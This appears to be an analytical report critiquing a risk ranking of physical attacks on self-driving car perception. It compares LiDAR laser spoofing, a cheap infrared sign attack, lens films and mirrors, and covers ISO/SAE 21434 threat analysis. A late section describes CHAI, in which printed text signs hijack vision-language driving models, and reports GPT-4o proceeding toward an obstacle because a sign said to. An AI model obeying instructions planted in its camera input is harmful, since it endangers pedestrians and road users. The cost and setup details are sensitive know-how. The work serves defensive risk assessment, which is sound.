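Chakraborty and Chen describe their levels as subjective and say that finding the actual values requires a user study. That study would need to estimate how likely someone is to use an attack, given how stealthy it is. This likelihood depends on attackers, some of whom may want to be seen, so neither survey of drivers measures it. Researchers could instead describe several attacks to people, vary only the chance of being noticed, and ask which one a person with a given motive would choose.

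Researchers would need to know how often people notice each attack. They should test drivers who are watching a moving scene while doing other things, and passers-by who encounter the object on a street, or in a realistic video of one, without knowing what the study is about. For each group, they should record separately who saw the object, who found it suspicious, who would report it or take control of the vehicle, and how long each response took. They should also test whether people notice the equipment and the installation, as well as the finished object. The study should include genuine advertisements and road repairs for comparison, because some people will report those too.

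Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Researchers would need about 900 people in each group to distinguish a reporting rate of 15% from one of 20% by the usual statistical standards.

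## Cost and ease of deployment

An attacker who expects to go unnoticed still needs equipment and has to get it into position. Chakraborty and Chen score these obstacles with two metrics. Attacker's cost is mainly the money needed to plan and carry out an attack, including tools, resources and personnel. Deployability is how easily an attack can be carried out on a real road, given the time, materials, expertise and other resources it takes. People are more likely to use an attack if its deployability is high and its cost is low.

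| Level | Deployability | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| High | Minimal effort, such as placing a poster: 2D printed images, 2D patches, 3D objects | Expensive materials or technology: 3D objects, light projection, laser and infrared light, sound |
| Medium | Moderate effort, such as covering a whole car: coated camouflage stickers | Specialised materials that may be hard to get: electromagnetic interference |
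| Low | Great skill or precision, such as aiming a laser: light projection, laser and infrared light, sound, electromagnetic interference | Cheap materials that anyone can get: 2D printed images, 2D patches, coated camouflage stickers |

Chakraborty and Chen don't define these levels in money or time, and they give a price only for the laser set-up, so two analysts could easily rate the same attack differently. For example, covering a whole car takes far more printed material than a patch does, but both have a Low cost rating.

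### Where the two ratings overlap

The definitions of cost and deployability both include resources, and the materials in one are hard to separate from the tools in the other. Expertise counts towards deployability, but an attacker who lacks it can hire an engineer, whose pay counts towards cost. Chakraborty and Chen mention both equipment and expertise in their example of a Medium cost, electromagnetic interference. The difficulty of aiming a laser lowers the attack's score twice, because it reduces deployability and the tracking system that solves it raises the cost.

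The ratings also treat design work inconsistently. Computing the pattern on a patch takes some knowledge of machine learning, but patches have High deployability because sticking one on a sign is easy. 3D objects have the same rating, although someone has to compute their shape. For lasers, however, Chakraborty and Chen count the technical knowledge required. A laser that a specialist had already built and programmed might also be fairly easy to use.

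### Six smaller questions

Most of the overlap would disappear if analysts rated six things separately:

- Money: the price of equipment and materials for someone who already has the skills.
- Preparation time: the hours of designing, building and testing before the attacker goes to the road.
- Skill: what the attacker, or a hired helper, must know how to do.
- Time on site: how long someone has to be at the road or beside the car.
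- Precision: how exactly the attacker must place, aim or time the equipment.
- Repeatability: how much of the work the attacker must redo for another car or another place.

The automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434 also rates equipment and expertise separately.

It matters, too, whether an attack is the first of its kind or a copy. Let *D* be the one-off cost of designing an attack, including skilled work, *E* the price of reusable equipment and *v* the cost of each use. Then *n* attacks cost

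*C(n) = D + E + n × v*

The Low cost rating for patches suits someone copying a published design better than someone creating one. Suppose a patch takes $5,000 of skilled work to design and $10 to print. A single attack costs $5,010, but 100 attacks cost $60 each. Suppose a laser takes $20,000 of work to design, $10,000 of equipment and $100 for each outing, so the first attack costs $30,100. If someone publishes both designs in full, a newcomer's first attack costs $10 with the patch and $10,100 with the laser. Publication therefore removes nearly all the cost of the patch but leaves about a third of the cost of the laser.

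### What the $10,000 laser includes

Chakraborty and Chen's laser set-up is hard to carry because several of its parts are laboratory instruments designed to stand on a bench, and they need electricity at the roadside. The set-up consists of a function generator to control the laser pulses, an oscilloscope to display electrical signals, an amplifier, a photodiode to detect light, a laser diode, lenses, a camera tracking system and a pan-tilt mount to aim the laser.

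The spoofing equipment is also hard to aim. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) describes earlier work with a similar camera and mount, which had attacked a LiDAR moving at no more than 5 kilometres an hour, from no more than 10 metres away. When Sato and colleagues tested the same kind of camera tracking indoors, it found the LiDAR every time at 5 metres but never at 10, where the sensor looked too small in the picture.

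They built a better system and published its costs, which total about $13,700, more than the figure in the Irvine report. The parts cost $2,300, including $1,100 for the laser section and $700 for finding and following the target. They also used a $6,700 function generator, $3,000 of power supplies and a $1,700 laptop.

But some of this money paid for research. The team chose an expensive generator to make it easy to try many settings, and they say a $200 to $400 device could replace it with some engineering effort. The total would then be about $7,300, or $5,600 for someone who already owns a laptop. An attacker with more skill can therefore save over $6,000, but this trade-off is easy to miss when one rating covers both money and personnel. Even the lower total is high compared with the price of a poster, so the High cost rating still seems right for lasers aimed at LiDAR.

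### Reaching a car at 60 kilometres an hour

Sato and colleagues built a system that keeps lasers aimed at a moving car. Nobody could do this reliably by hand, because a car driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 110 metres in under seven seconds, and at 100 metres an aiming error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres. The system finds the car with an infrared camera, which detects the light that the car's LiDAR emits, and a motor turns the lasers to follow it. The beam is 60 centimetres wide, compared with 2.5 to 8 centimetres in earlier systems, so the aim can be less exact. The equipment replaces much of the skill that an operator would have needed.

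The team tested the attack on a private road, with a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. They drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards the pedestrian four times at each of six speeds. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding the driver's reaction time. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds.

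Some newer LiDARs resist this attack better because they use pulse fingerprinting, which varies the gap between pairs of pulses and accepts only echoes with the right gap. The team designed a stronger attack to get past it. At 60 kilometres an hour, this attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances over 40 metres and 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. But with that LiDAR, the detection software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at 20 to 30 metres even without an attack, so the laser apparently made no difference at the distance that mattered most for braking.

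In all the high-speed tests, a person drove the car and the researchers measured only what the software detected. They also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. It hit an inflatable model car at speeds of up to 5 kilometres an hour and stopped for a nonexistent wall at up to 15 kilometres an hour. A laser has hidden a pedestrian from a LiDAR at city speeds, but has changed a self-driving vehicle's behaviour only at low speeds. Sato and colleagues think crashes at higher speeds are very likely feasible, but their test site did not allow them to check.

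The attacker still needs a straight, flat road and must know the LiDAR's height in advance. The system also tracks only one LiDAR, while Waymo's latest cars have four. An attacker could use more systems to target several sensors at once, but each extra system would add thousands of dollars. The researchers note that targeting several sensors may be unnecessary, since usually only one LiDAR scans any given area.

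*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against moving targets because it requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor. The 2025 tests weaken the first two points, since automatic aiming worked at 60 kilometres an hour and the basic hiding attack does not have to match the timing of the LiDAR's scan. Continuous interaction is still necessary, because the car detects objects normally again once it leaves the beam.

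Lasers can also disrupt localisation, the software that works out a car's position by matching LiDAR scans to a map. The Irvine ranking does not cover localisation. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, on real vehicles with all three localisation methods tested. It used a score to find the places where spoofing would work best. An attacker who followed this method would need time to prepare for each new site, so the attack is harder to repeat than the equipment alone suggests. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) assumes a single roadside device and an attacker who knows the car's LiDAR model and route but cannot see its software or data.

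Electromagnetic interference requires less precise aiming, but the attacker must be closer. In one test for *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), the attacker held an antenna inside a car that drove close to the target vehicle. The attack hid a chosen object more than 80% of the time, but only within 4 metres and with the target moving at less than 10 kilometres an hour. An attacker would have to drive alongside or behind the victim throughout the attack. The Low deployability rating for this class still seems reasonable, although the difficulty of aiming is no longer the main reason for it.

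### An infrared lamp for under $50

In the Irvine ranking, infrared lamps are in the same class as the $10,000 laser. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, set out to make an infrared attack on sign recognition that was cheap, quick to prepare and deploy, and effective on different cameras and in changing light.

Many cameras can detect near-infrared light, which people can't see. Earlier attackers could project a precise infrared pattern onto a sign with a projector costing tens of thousands of dollars, or shine a less precise spot with a laser set-up costing thousands. Zimmer and colleagues instead put a printed transparent film in front of an ordinary infrared torch. The equipment costs less than $50, takes a few tens of seconds to set up, and is small enough to hide behind a bush, at about 10 by 10 by 20 centimetres.

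In road-sign tests, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, depending on the lighting, distance and angle. The researchers also tested it from a vehicle moving at up to 30 kilometres an hour, half the top speed in the LiDAR tests. Unlike the cheaper laser attacks, it can make the software report a wrong sign that the attacker has chosen. The pattern still works despite small errors in position and changes in brightness.

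The $50 covers only the equipment. To compute the pattern, the attacker has to run many altered pictures through the sign-reading model and check the confidence score for each answer. Zimmer and colleagues call this black-box access, although access to the scores makes it grey-box. They suggest getting the scores through a debug interface on a car, which would take skill and a suitable vehicle. A transfer attack would avoid the need for these scores, but might fail on the real car.

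The attack also works only if the camera has no filter that blocks infrared light. The researchers say that modern cars, including the Tesla Model 3, often lack one, because filters cost money and make it harder to see in the dark. They also assume that the car relies on cameras alone. A car that checks signs against a map might ignore a false sign, although they argue that it would probably brake if the sign gave a much lower speed limit than the map.

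For a car that meets these conditions, an attacker mainly needs skill and preparation. Once they have a working pattern, deploying it takes almost no money or time on site.

### A film over the sensor

An attacker can avoid aiming by attaching something to the car. In *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* (listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026), Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich covered cameras and LiDARs with a film that bends light by a fixed angle, so that the sensor looks in a slightly different direction from the one the software assumes.

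A 20-degree shift would make an object 10 metres straight ahead appear about 3.4 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane. In laboratory tests and on a research vehicle, shifts of this size significantly disrupted lane detection and the software that estimates a car's movement from its LiDAR scans, which could cause a car to cross into the opposite lane. The object detector reported objects in the wrong places but remained almost as confident, so a monitor that checked only for falling confidence would probably miss the attack.

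A piece of film is probably much cheaper than a laser and its controls, and attaching it takes neither a tracking system nor knowledge of the car's model. However, the attacker has to touch the sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) notes this requirement, but adds that both kinds of sensor are accessible from outside the car and that owners seldom check them for tape. This argument is convincing for a private car parked on the street overnight, but less convincing for a robotaxi, because its operator can inspect the sensors between trips.

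Unlike a patch on a stop sign, which may affect every vulnerable car that passes, a film affects only one car. But the film travels with that car, so the attacker can be far away when something goes wrong. The attacker can't choose where this happens, though, and the driver or the company may notice the fault at low speed before anyone gets hurt. The scratched lens in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* has the same trade-off.

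None of the eight Irvine classes fits these attacks well. Patches are the closest, but they go on an object that the camera sees. By the Irvine levels, a film on an unguarded parked car would probably have Low cost and High deployability, the same as a printed picture. Deployability does not rate access separately, so a film on a car in a locked garage would get the same ratings.

### Ratings that newer equipment has made doubtful

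The ratings for laser and infrared light are the most doubtful. The class is rated High cost and Low deployability, which suits a laser that has to follow a moving LiDAR. But the class also includes a $50 lamp that someone can set up in under a minute, which has Low cost and at least Medium deployability by the same definitions. Splitting the class into lasers against LiDAR and infrared light against cameras would solve most of the problem.

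Automatic aiming also makes the Low deployability rating for lasers less certain. Chakraborty and Chen chose that rating because laser attacks require precise aiming and advanced technical knowledge, and the new system does the aiming. Chen co-wrote the study that demonstrated the system, less than a year after the Irvine report came out. But an attacker still has to build the system and take it to a suitable road, so raising the rating to Medium would be hard to justify until the equipment is easier to obtain and carry.

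The High cost of 3D objects is also open to question. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla et al., 2025) describes custom-made objects, such as 3D-printed ones, as expensive, and instead uses ordinary mirrors, which reflect the LiDAR's light and can create false obstacles or hide real ones. According to USENIX, in the version presented at VehicleSec, mirrors of 0.18 square metres, costing under $60, were enough to cause false detections and unsafe driving. A flat mirror may not belong in the 3D object class because it doesn't have a computed shape, but it costs much less and poses a similar problem for a manufacturer that relies on LiDAR.

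Chakraborty and Chen don't explain why they rate the cost of light projection and sound as High, and the newer studies of lasers, lamps and films give no reason to change either rating. Those studies also don't affect the ratings for printed images and patches, which are already the best possible for the attacker on both metrics. As equipment improves, other attacks can match these ratings but can't exceed them on a three-level scale.

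### What a published design saves the next attacker

The first person to use an attack has to discover the weakness and work out how to exploit it. Someone with only the research paper still has to rebuild the attack, as Wang and colleagues had to do with three hiding attacks. Someone with the code only has to run it on a suitable model, and someone with a finished pattern that works on the target car only has to print it. The High deployability rating for patches fully applies only to this last person.

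Zimmer and colleagues released their code and the first open collection of infrared traffic sign images, so a later attacker doesn't have to work out how infrared light changes a sign's colours or write the program that computes the pattern. Manufacturers can use the same material to test their cameras. The researchers also designed a detector for the attack. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was as high as 99%.

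Sato and colleagues put videos and detailed hardware configurations on their project websites. These could save an imitator months of trial and error, but the imitator would still have to buy, assemble and align the equipment. Publication therefore lowers the skill needed for a laser attack less than it does for a patch or an infrared pattern, where most of the work is in the software.

AI could have a similar effect. In a keynote at VehicleSec, André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity warned that it may make attacks cheaper and less technically demanding, so that more people could carry them out. For physical attacks, it would mostly make the design stage cheaper and easier. An AI system can help write the program that computes a pattern, but the attacker still has to buy the laser and take it to the road.

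Changes in cars can also make attacks harder and more expensive again. Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats older attacks that depended on predicting it. To attack LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting, Sato and colleagues had to add a receiver and use some knowledge of how the LiDAR scans. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, not to prevent attacks, but the features may still make a published attack design for an older LiDAR useless against a newer one.

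## How three ratings become one ranking

Chakraborty and Chen combined the ratings for stealth, cost and deployability into one score by giving each rating a number and multiplying the numbers. Printed images came first with the highest possible score, and three classes tied for last with the lowest.

### Four steps and seven metrics

Chakraborty and Chen collected the published attacks and examined the steps an attacker would have to take to carry one out. They used those steps to choose their metrics, the properties that affect whether someone would use an attack. They then rated each attack class and combined the ratings into a score. Their report doesn't set out the attacker's steps, so readers can't check whether the metrics cover all of them.

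There are seven metrics. So far Chakraborty and Chen have scored only deployability, stealthiness and attacker's cost, which they consider the most direct. They plan to add the other four:

- Attacker's knowledge: whether the attack needs white-box, grey-box or black-box knowledge of the target.
- Effectiveness: usually measured by the attack success rate.
- Robustness: how well the attack works in different conditions, such as bad weather or poor light.
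- Evaluation level: whether researchers tested the attack on one component, in a simulation or on a whole vehicle.

Attacker's knowledge could make a large difference to the scores. Someone can use a photograph of a pedestrian without knowing anything about the car, but many patches require white-box knowledge. If that requirement cut a patch's score to a third, the patch would score 0.22 instead of 0.67, compared with 1 for printed images. Evaluation level is an odd metric to include because it describes the research rather than the attack. A lack of whole-car testing doesn't make a poster harder to put up, although it may make an attacker less confident that the poster will work.

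### The formula and the scores

Let *R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ* be an attack's ratings on *n* metrics, and let *P(A | Rᵢ)* be the likelihood that an attacker uses attack *A*, given one of those ratings. The score is

*Risk(A) = P(A | R₁) × P(A | R₂) × … × P(A | Rₙ)*

Chakraborty and Chen say they multiply the ratings because they designed the metrics to affect the likelihood independently. High deployability and high stealthiness help the attacker, so High counts as 1, Medium as 2/3 and Low as 1/3. For cost, the values of High and Low are swapped because a high cost deters the attacker.

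| Attack class | Value for deployability | Value for stealthiness | Value for cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D printed images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2D patches | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Coated camouflage stickers | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3D objects | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser and infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
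| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

For example, camouflage stickers score 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/9, or 0.44. Patches rate lower than printed images only on stealth, and camouflage stickers rate lower than patches only on deployability. Chakraborty and Chen conclude that the top three classes deserve the most attention from engineers and policymakers.

They call this the first quantitative risk assessment of physical attacks on self-driving cars, but say the values are subjective and that finding the real ones requires a user study. They do claim the values are in the right order, so a higher value means people are more likely to use the attack.

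The scale also has a minimum score of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.04, so the last three classes tie however much they differ in practice. Equipment costing a million dollars would get the same cost rating as the $10,000 laser.

### Why the scores are not probabilities

The values of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 are only meant as a scale, so the scores are not probabilities. If they were, an attacker would be certain to use a printed image and would also have a 67% chance of using a patch. The formula would be wrong even if someone replaced the values with real probabilities from a user study.

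To see why, imagine picking one attack at random from all those available. Let *A* now mean that people use it, and let *R₁* to *Rₙ* be its ratings. Bayes' rule gives

*P(A | R₁, …, Rₙ) = P(A) × P(R₁, …, Rₙ | A) / P(R₁, …, Rₙ)*

Now assume that the ratings are independent of one another among the attacks that people use. This is called conditional independence given *A*, and it means that

*P(R₁, …, Rₙ | A) = P(R₁ | A) × … × P(Rₙ | A)*

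Bayes' rule also applies to each rating separately:

*P(Rᵢ | A) = P(A | Rᵢ) × P(Rᵢ) / P(A)*

Putting these together gives the exact expression:

*P(A | R₁, …, Rₙ) = P(A)¹⁻ⁿ × (P(A | R₁) × … × P(A | Rₙ)) × (P(R₁) × … × P(Rₙ)) / P(R₁, …, Rₙ)*

The Irvine formula has only the product of the *P(A | Rᵢ)* terms. It leaves out *P(A)¹⁻ⁿ*, which depends on how often people use attacks in general, and the final fraction, which depends on how often the ratings occur together.

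The error can be large. Suppose people use 10% of all attacks. Half are cheap, half are easy to deploy and half are stealthy, independently of one another. People use 20% of the attacks in each of these groups. For an attack with all three advantages, the Irvine formula gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, which is lower than the 10% for an attack chosen at random. The exact expression multiplies the 0.8% by *P(A)¹⁻ⁿ*, which is 0.1⁻², or 100, and by the final fraction, which is 1, so the answer is 80%.

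The missing power of *P(A)* doesn't affect the order, because it is the same for every attack, but the final fraction can. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) derives a product rule with the same power for combining the outputs of several pattern-recognition programs. That rule compares different labels for one object, so the probability of the measurements is the same for every label and can be left out. But a ranking of attacks compares different sets of ratings, and some sets are much more common than others.

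Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, reach a similar result with odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p / (1 − p)*. If two sources start from the same prior probability *π* and have independent evidence, the combined odds are

*o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π*

Without the last factor, the calculation counts the prior twice, unless the prior is exactly one half. The inputs must also be calibrated, so that events given a probability of 67% happen about 67% of the time. Tammet and colleagues show that different rules can lead to the same decision with different probabilities. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63, so both rules favour "yes". Similarly, the Irvine ranking could be in the right order even though a patch is not twice as likely as a 3D object to be used.

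The order is certain to be right if the values on each metric are proportional to the true likelihoods, the ratings are independent among the attacks that people use, and the final fraction is the same for every class. It can still be right when these conditions fail, as long as the errors are too small to swap any two classes. The condition on the final fraction looks doubtful. All four classes with Low deployability also have Low stealthiness, so the ratings tend to occur together.

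As a rough check, we can treat the eight classes as all the attacks that exist and count how often each rating occurs. The final fraction is then about 0.09 for camouflage stickers and 0.38 for 3D objects. Multiplying by these fractions gives 3D objects a score of 0.13 and camouflage stickers 0.04, so 3D objects move into third place. The other classes stay in the same order. Eight classes are far too few for a reliable estimate, and grouping the attacks differently would give different fractions, but the result shows how easily third place can change.

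### Why the top three could be different

Part of the ranking doesn't depend on the numbers. If one attack is at least as good for the attacker as another on all three metrics, and better on at least one, any sensible rule should put it higher. This alone puts printed images first, followed by patches, camouflage stickers, electromagnetic interference and the three tied classes.

The exception is 3D objects, which have the best rating on two metrics and the worst on the third. They belong below printed images and above the last three classes, but could come anywhere from second to fifth. If a High cost deterred only 30% of attackers, 3D objects would score 0.7 and overtake patches. If it deterred 95%, they would score 0.05 and fall below electromagnetic interference.

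Chakraborty and Chen use the same three values for every metric. Keep the best value at 1, and write the Medium value as *m* and the worst as *l* (the value for Low deployability, Low stealthiness or High cost). Camouflage stickers then score *m × m × 1 = m²*, and 3D objects score *1 × 1 × l = l*. Camouflage stickers are ahead only if

*m² > l*

With the Irvine values, camouflage stickers score *m²*, or 0.44, and 3D objects score *l*, or 0.33. If *l* stays at 1/3, stickers score higher only when Medium is set above about 0.58. If Medium were 0.5, stickers would score 0.25 and 3D objects would be in the top three.

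The Irvine values are equally spaced, so camouflage stickers always rank higher, because the square of the midpoint between *l* and 1 is greater than *l*. But there is no evidence that attackers see the levels as equally spaced. Someone could just as reasonably suppose that each step down halves the likelihood of use, which gives values of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the two classes would tie at 0.25.

The ranking also depends on the choice to multiply the values. An analyst could instead add them, which lets a strength on one metric make up for a weakness on another, or take the lowest of the three, on the view that an attack's worst feature determines how attractive it is.

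| Attack class | Product | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D printed images | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2D patches | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Coated camouflage stickers | 0.44 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 3D objects | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Light projection, laser and infrared light, sound | 0.04 each | 1 each | 0.33 each |

Printed images rank first under every rule. With the sum, camouflage stickers and 3D objects tie for third. With the minimum, camouflage stickers tie with patches, and all the other classes except printed images tie for last.

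The minimum makes sense for an attacker who can't afford the equipment, since stealth can't make up for that. The sum makes more sense when the ratings are uncertain. In experiments by Kittler and colleagues, which included verifying people's identity from their faces and voices, adding worked better than multiplying, and their analysis attributed this to the sum being less sensitive to errors in the inputs. The sum is less sensitive here too. If the cost of 3D objects should be rated Medium instead of High, the product of their ratings doubles but the sum rises by only 14%. However, Kittler and colleagues could check the rules against correct answers, and nobody has a record of attackers' choices to check this ranking against.

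### What happens when one rating changes

A new product or technique can change the ranking as much as a new formula can. If 3D printing became cheap enough for a Medium cost rating, 3D objects would score 0.67, tie with patches and push camouflage stickers down to fourth. With a Low cost rating, they would score 1 and tie with printed images for first place. The sum and the minimum would produce the same two ties.

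The mirrors cost under $60, so misleading LiDAR with an object may already be cheaper than its High cost rating implies. But the High stealthiness rating is also doubtful, and the two corrections would partly cancel out. With both ratings at Medium, 3D objects would score 0.44, the same as camouflage stickers.

Patches could also move up the ranking. Chakraborty and Chen rated them Medium for stealthiness because of their noise-like patterns, but note that newer patches look more natural. A patch that passers-by mistake for an ordinary sticker would have High stealthiness and score 1, so the class might need separate ratings for noisy and natural-looking patches.

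The largest change comes from splitting up the laser and infrared light class. Zimmer and colleagues' $50 infrared lamp has Low cost and at least Medium deployability. Even with Low stealthiness, it would score 0.22, six times its class's score. If hiding it behind a bush raised its stealthiness to Medium, it would score 0.44 and tie with camouflage stickers. A manufacturer that read only the class score would rank this lamp last.

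### Does stealth deserve as much weight as cost?

Multiplying the three values gives the metrics equal weight. An analyst can change the weights by raising each value to a power, so a metric with a power of 2 counts twice as much as one with a power of 1. One survey has asked people who build potential target systems which metric matters most, but none has asked attackers.

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) questioned people in industry, mostly engineers who develop or test algorithms. Some worked on autonomous driving. The study compared attacks that change each pixel too little for people to notice with visible attacks, such as a patch or coloured light. Of the respondents, 78% thought the visible attacks were more harmful and 98% thought they were easier to carry out, although academic papers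 usually treat invisibility as essential.

All the respondents said an attack is a greater threat if the equipment costs very little. More than 90% also mentioned simple equipment and the ability to produce many attacks quickly, while only 24% mentioned simple technical principles. The researchers then asked them to rank three factors. The most common answer, given by more than 40%, put ease of operation first, ease of learning the attack second and not needing expert knowledge third. There were six possible orders, so each would have received about 17% if respondents had answered at random.

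Ease of operation covers cheap equipment, easy deployment and mass production. The survey therefore suggests that cost and deployability should count more than stealth. If stealth were left out, printed images and patches would both score 1, camouflage stickers 0.67 and 3D objects 0.33, so the top three would stay the same, with a bigger lead.

This doesn't settle which attack ranks third. 3D objects would overtake camouflage stickers if deployability and stealth together counted more than about 2.7 times as much as cost, compared with twice as much under equal weights. More weight for cost favours camouflage stickers and more weight for deployability favours 3D objects, but the survey combined cost and deployability in a single factor.

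There are also several reasons to be careful with the survey itself:

- The paper gives the number of respondents as 40, but its table of their ages and jobs adds up to 50. The percentages fit 50 better, since 78% of 40 people is not a whole number.
- Cao and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they had to rely on what the respondents said about their jobs.
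- One of the attacks was the researchers' own, which uses coloured light to make a printed photograph pass as a live face. The respondents rated it the most threatening. In the best laboratory conditions it succeeded 88% of the time, but in a small test on two companies' products it fooled the check for live faces only 10.6% and 3.2% of the time.
- The questions about harm and ease together measure something broader than daily-life risk, which leaves out harm.

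A face scanner at a door often has nobody watching it, so an attacker has less reason to hide there than on a street with passers-by and drivers. The survey is decent evidence that people who defend these systems worry most about cheap, easy attacks, but weak evidence about how much stealth matters to a roadside attacker.

### Scoring a sign that the car reads

The Irvine survey of papers ended in 2023, so it doesn't cover attacks on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. Some experimental driving systems use such models to decide what the car should do next. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", describes the attack behind the Santa Cruz "Proceed" sign. The attack is a printed sign with a short instruction that the model may obey. A computer search selects the sign's wording and colours.

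The researchers tested the signs on DriveLM, a driving system that asks a model a series of questions about pictures from six cameras. They added the signs digitally to photographs of real streets. They also printed signs for a small robot car with another robot in its way, where the correct command was to stop. They used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, and counted how often each one gave the command that the attacker wanted:

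| Test | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street pictures | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new street pictures | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

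The researchers had not used the new street pictures to design the signs. On the pictures they had used, the success rates were almost the same, at 81.8% for GPT-4o and 54.7% for InternVL. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly what the car will see.

The column without a sign shows that InternVL gave the attacker's command a third of the time on the new street pictures. Adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o. In one robot test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still gave the command to proceed because of the sign.

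The attack has Low cost under the Irvine definitions because it needs only a printed sign, and High deployability because someone only has to put the sign where a camera can see it. Its stealthiness depends on the place and the wording. A sign that looks like ordinary street furniture would have High stealthiness and a total score of 1, the same as printed images. One that looks odd on close inspection would score 0.67, and a person holding up "Proceed" beside a busy crosswalk might score only 0.33.

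Burbano and colleagues also describe ways to make the sign less conspicuous. DriveLM followed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which many English-speaking passers-by would not understand. An attacker could also show the text on a removable display and delete it afterwards, which would leave less evidence but cost more than using paper.

The score leaves out how much the attacker has to know. Burbano and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker can't see inside the model, but the attacker can send the model test pictures and knows the written instructions the driving system gives it. The researchers argue that such instructions often appear in product documentation or leak. Without the instructions, designing an effective sign would probably be harder, although a copied sign might still work.

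It also leaves out how well the attack works compared with others. In a simulated drone landing, the researchers tried a conventional patch on another vision-language model. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% when it covered an impractically large 64%. If cars come to depend on such models, text signs may become much more attractive than patches, but the two would score about the same on the three metrics.

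The most important omission is whether any car on the road would obey the sign. Ismail asked the industry about this in February 2026. Mobileye, which supplies self-driving technology to carmakers, replied that the attack would be a concern only if a single model handled everything from sensing to control. Its own system combines several models with separate safety checks. It also compares signs with data from other vehicles, so it can give less weight to a new sign that no other vehicle has followed. A source at a self-driving company told Ismail that vision-language models did not yet have sole control of any production car. Both sources have an interest in reassuring the public, but Burbano and colleagues did not test a commercial car, so their results don't contradict these claims.

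An attack can therefore score 1 even though there may be no cars on the road that it works on. Adding effectiveness to the score wouldn't fully solve this, because a success rate on DriveLM doesn't show how many cars use a similar system. An analyst would also need to measure exposure, the share of cars on local roads that the attack could affect. That share may grow. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-wrote the study, expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

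## Why the automotive standard gives a different order

Carmakers have a standard for rating attacks, ISO/SAE 21434, released in August 2021. It rates both how much harm an attack would do and how easily someone could carry it out. When researchers applied it to attacks on cameras, most attacks using stickers or printed patterns got low or middling ratings, and several using lasers or projectors got the highest. This is nearly the reverse of the Irvine order.

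### The steps of a TARA

The standard's procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). ISO/SAE (2021) limits the standard to electrical and electronic systems within road vehicles. A stop sign isn't part of a vehicle, so the analyst can treat it only as a means of attacking the vehicle, not as something to protect.

Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe six activities, which lead to a decision about treatment. For a car that reads stop signs, they might go like this:

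1. Asset: the analyst lists what needs protecting, and from what. Here it is the list of objects that the perception software reports, which has to be correct. If it isn't, the car may drive through a junction and hit someone. The standard calls this a damage scenario.
2. Threat scenario: the analyst names a possible cause, such as someone altering a stop sign so that the software misreads it.
3. Impact: the analyst rates the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, money, operation of the vehicle and privacy.
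4. Attack path: the analyst works out what the attacker would have to do, for example obtain the model, compute a pattern, print it and stick it on the sign.
5. Attack feasibility: the analyst rates the path High, Medium, Low or Very Low. High means that it takes little effort.
6. Risk level: a table or formula combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
7. Treatment: the company decides what to do, such as retraining the model to reduce the risk, or accepting the risk and monitoring it.

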